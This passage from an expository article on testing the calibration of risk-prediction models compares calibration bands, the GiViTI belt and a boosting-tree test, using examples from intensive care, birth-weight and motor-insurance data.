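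The band is narrower where the curve is flat and near 0 and 1, where outcomes vary less. Lowering the confidence level barely narrows it, because its width depends mostly on the correction for the number of blocks. Going from 95% to 50% only moves the limits from 5.3 standard errors to 4.9.

Showing that the model in the running example is within two points of the diagonal at every prediction would take on the order of 20 million cases. Showing that its average error is within two points takes about 10,400 cases for 80% power. An intermediate option is to test the predictions that matter most, such as those near a clinic's treatment threshold. If the threshold is 20%, the clinic could test predictions between 15% and 25%, which make up about 10,000 of 100,000 cases. The 90% interval for their average error would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 points, which is within the two-point tolerance. The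 clinic might accept that as sufficient if it had chosen the range before seeing the data.

### The GiViTI calibration belt

The GiViTI calibration belt, named after the Italian intensive care research group that developed it, is an alternative that needs much less data because it assumes more about the curve. Finazzi and colleagues extend Cox's straight line for the log-odds to a polynomial, adding a higher power only if it clearly improves the fit, and compute a confidence band for the fitted curve. The band excludes the diagonal at some prediction exactly when a test on the polynomial's coefficients rejects perfect calibration.

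For 194 patients in one intensive care unit, the procedure selected a straight line. The 95% belt lay below the diagonal for predicted mortality above 83%, so the sickest patients died less often than predicted. For 2,644 patients from 103 Italian units, an older model called SAPS II predicted too many deaths when predicted risk was above 25%, but was well calibrated for less severely ill patients. Finazzi and colleagues attribute the overprediction to 15 years of improving care.

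Dimitriadis and colleagues compared a 2014 version of the belt with their own band. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each of many calibration curves, with sample sizes from 512 to 32,768. The belt rarely achieved the intended 95% coverage, except when the curve was the diagonal or had an S shape that a line on the log-odds scale can fit. It did worst on curves with kinks or jumps. A belt that misses the true curve could lead an analyst to approve a bad model, so its small width is an advantage only if the polynomial approximates the curve well.

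In every setting where the true curve never decreased, their own band contained it more than 99.8% of the time. This coverage is averaged over all predictions, so the share of samples in which the band contains the whole curve could be lower. But in 162 of 192 settings the coverage was exactly 100%, so the band never missed the curve in any sample. The band is much wider than a 95% guarantee requires.

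### Birth weights

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the band to models that predict low birth weight, defined as below 2,500 grams. The data cover 3,864,754 births in the United States in 2017, and 8.1% of the babies had a low birth weight. They held out a million births for validation and fitted three models to the rest, using risk factors such as the mother's age, body mass index and smoking.

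| Model | Difference from the others | Hosmer-Lemeshow | What the calibration band showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | weeks of gestation in four categories | p ≈ 0 | contains the diagonal everywhere |
| Second | weeks of gestation as a continuous number | p ≈ 0 | curve falls somewhere between 0.1% and 2.7%; miscalibrated there and above 20% |
| Third | a different link between risk factors and probability | p ≈ 0 | miscalibrated below 10% |

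The Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejects all three models on both the fitting and the validation data, so it doesn't help choose between them. The calibration band does distinguish them, and it shows where the second and third are miscalibrated. When the first model predicts a risk of 5%, the band puts the true risk between 4.6% and 6.7%.

The band is weak evidence that the first model is well calibrated, although Dimitriadis and colleagues say it indicates this "by including the diagonal line". The Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value of practically zero shows that the model has some error, and the band contains the diagonal partly because it has little power to exclude it. In the running example with 100,000 cases, the band would almost always contain the whole diagonal, even though the Hosmer-Lemeshow test would almost always reject the model.

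Their second argument is better because it relies on how narrow the band is. A prediction of 5% could be anywhere from 0.4 percentage points too high to 1.7 points too low. The data therefore support a tolerance of 1.7 points at this prediction, but not 1 point. The true risk could be 34% higher than predicted, so a clinic with a relative tolerance of 10% could not approve the model on this evidence.

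Checking calibration near a single predicted value could give a more precise estimate. If 10,000 of the held-out births had predictions close to 5%, the 90% interval for their event rate would extend only about 0.4 percentage points to each side. That interval would apply only to those births, while the band covers every prediction.

### If the curve falls somewhere

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the curve never falls. Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for a nearly calibrated model. If the curve stays within m of the diagonal, it can't fall by more than 2m.

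A violation can also show up in the data, because if true risks fall as predictions rise, the upper limit from one block may drop below the lower limit from another. If the limits cross anywhere, the analyst can reject the assumption at the 5% level, as happened with the second birth-weight model. The table shows how often this test detected a dip in the middle of the simulated curve. The size of the fall is calculated from the curve's formula.

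| Largest fall in true risk | 2,048 cases | 8,192 cases | 32,768 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 points | 0% | 1% | 89% |
| 14 points | 1% | 71% | 100% |
| 27 points | 81% | 100% | 100% |

The test never detected the smallest fall, but that does little harm because the band would show the miscalibration. In that case the curve falls from 52% to 48% while the predictions rise from 38% to 62%, so it is about 14 points from the diagonal at both ends.

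Curves with many short waves are more dangerous, as in the undetectable models of Lee and colleagues. If the waves are short enough, every block averages over many of them, so the band closes in on the diagonal as the sample grows and the limits don't cross. An analyst would then approve a model that is off by up to 29 points. The assumption of a rising curve excludes such models in advance, much as the smoothness assumption does for T-Cal.

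Dimitriadis and colleagues also prove that widening the band on each side by the largest fall in the curve restores the guarantee. But the data provide only a lower confidence limit for that fall, so they can show that the curve falls but can't rule it out. Justifying the assumption that the curve never falls therefore requires knowledge of the model.

### Other kinds of outcome

*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich, 2025) extends the band from yes-or-no events to counts and amounts. It covers binomial, Poisson, negative binomial, gamma and normal outcomes, so an insurer can check predicted numbers of claims as well as probabilities.

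They applied it to 678,007 French motor insurance policies and rejected calibration because some predicted claim rates fell outside the band. After they recalibrated the model with isotonic regression, all predictions lay inside. This is weak evidence of calibration, because they recalibrated the model on the same policies that they used to build the band. An independent set of policies would give a fairer test.

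Delong and colleagues also describe a reversed test whose null hypothesis is that the error exceeds the tolerance at almost every prediction. Rejecting it shows only that the error is within the tolerance for some predictions. A model that is accurate for predictions below 5% and wrong by 20 percentage points elsewhere could pass. To approve the model as a whole, an analyst should test the null hypothesis that the error exceeds the tolerance at some prediction, and reject it only if the band is within the tolerance everywhere.

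Their simulations confirm that the band is conservative. When they used it to test exact calibration at the 5% level, the test rejected a perfectly calibrated model in 5 of 1,000 samples, instead of the expected 50 or so. When the predictions ranged from 10 to 15 and were all off by 0.5, it rejected the model in 291 of 1,000 samples. These predictions took only six values, and merging cases with equal predictions cut the number of blocks from about 500,000 to 21, which raised the rejections to 995. Merging cases whose predictions are only close also narrows the band, but the guarantee then holds only approximately.

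### A comparison with boosted trees

*Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (Gatti, 2026) compares the band with a test designed for high power. The test fits boosted trees, a flexible prediction method, to part of the data and records where they predict more or fewer claims than the model under test. It then multiplies each residual in fresh data by +1 or −1, depending on the direction of the difference, and checks whether the average is zero.

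Gatti simulated 100 versions of a Swiss motor insurance data set with 500,000 policies and known true claim rates. The table shows how many of the 100 versions each test rejected when the models were fitted to 60% of the policies.

| Model | Calibration band | Boosting test, strong calibration | Boosting test, calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim rates | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Generalised linear model | 1 | 100 | 100 |
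| Boosted trees | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Overfitted neural network | 94 | 100 | 100 |

Gatti compares the first two columns of results as tests of strong calibration, which requires the right prediction for every combination of characteristics. This puts the band at a disadvantage because it groups policies by their predictions and can't detect errors that cancel within a group. For example, when a model gave every driver the same average rate, the boosting test rejected its strong calibration every time, but its calibration curve only 4 times.

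The last column is the fairer comparison. The generalised linear model's calibration curve departs from the diagonal, and the band failed to detect this in 99 of 100 data sets. For the boosted-tree model, Gatti's plot of average claims against average predictions in ten groups stays close to the diagonal. Gatti suggests that the errors may be confined to small ranges of predictions within the groups. They may also be too small to matter. The 100 rejections out of 100 don't show which explanation is right.

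Higher power in the boosting test doesn't help an analyst approve a model. The average signed residual can't exceed the expected calibration error, so the test can only show that the error is at least a certain size. To approve the model, the analyst needs an upper limit on the error, which a band or a confidence interval provides.
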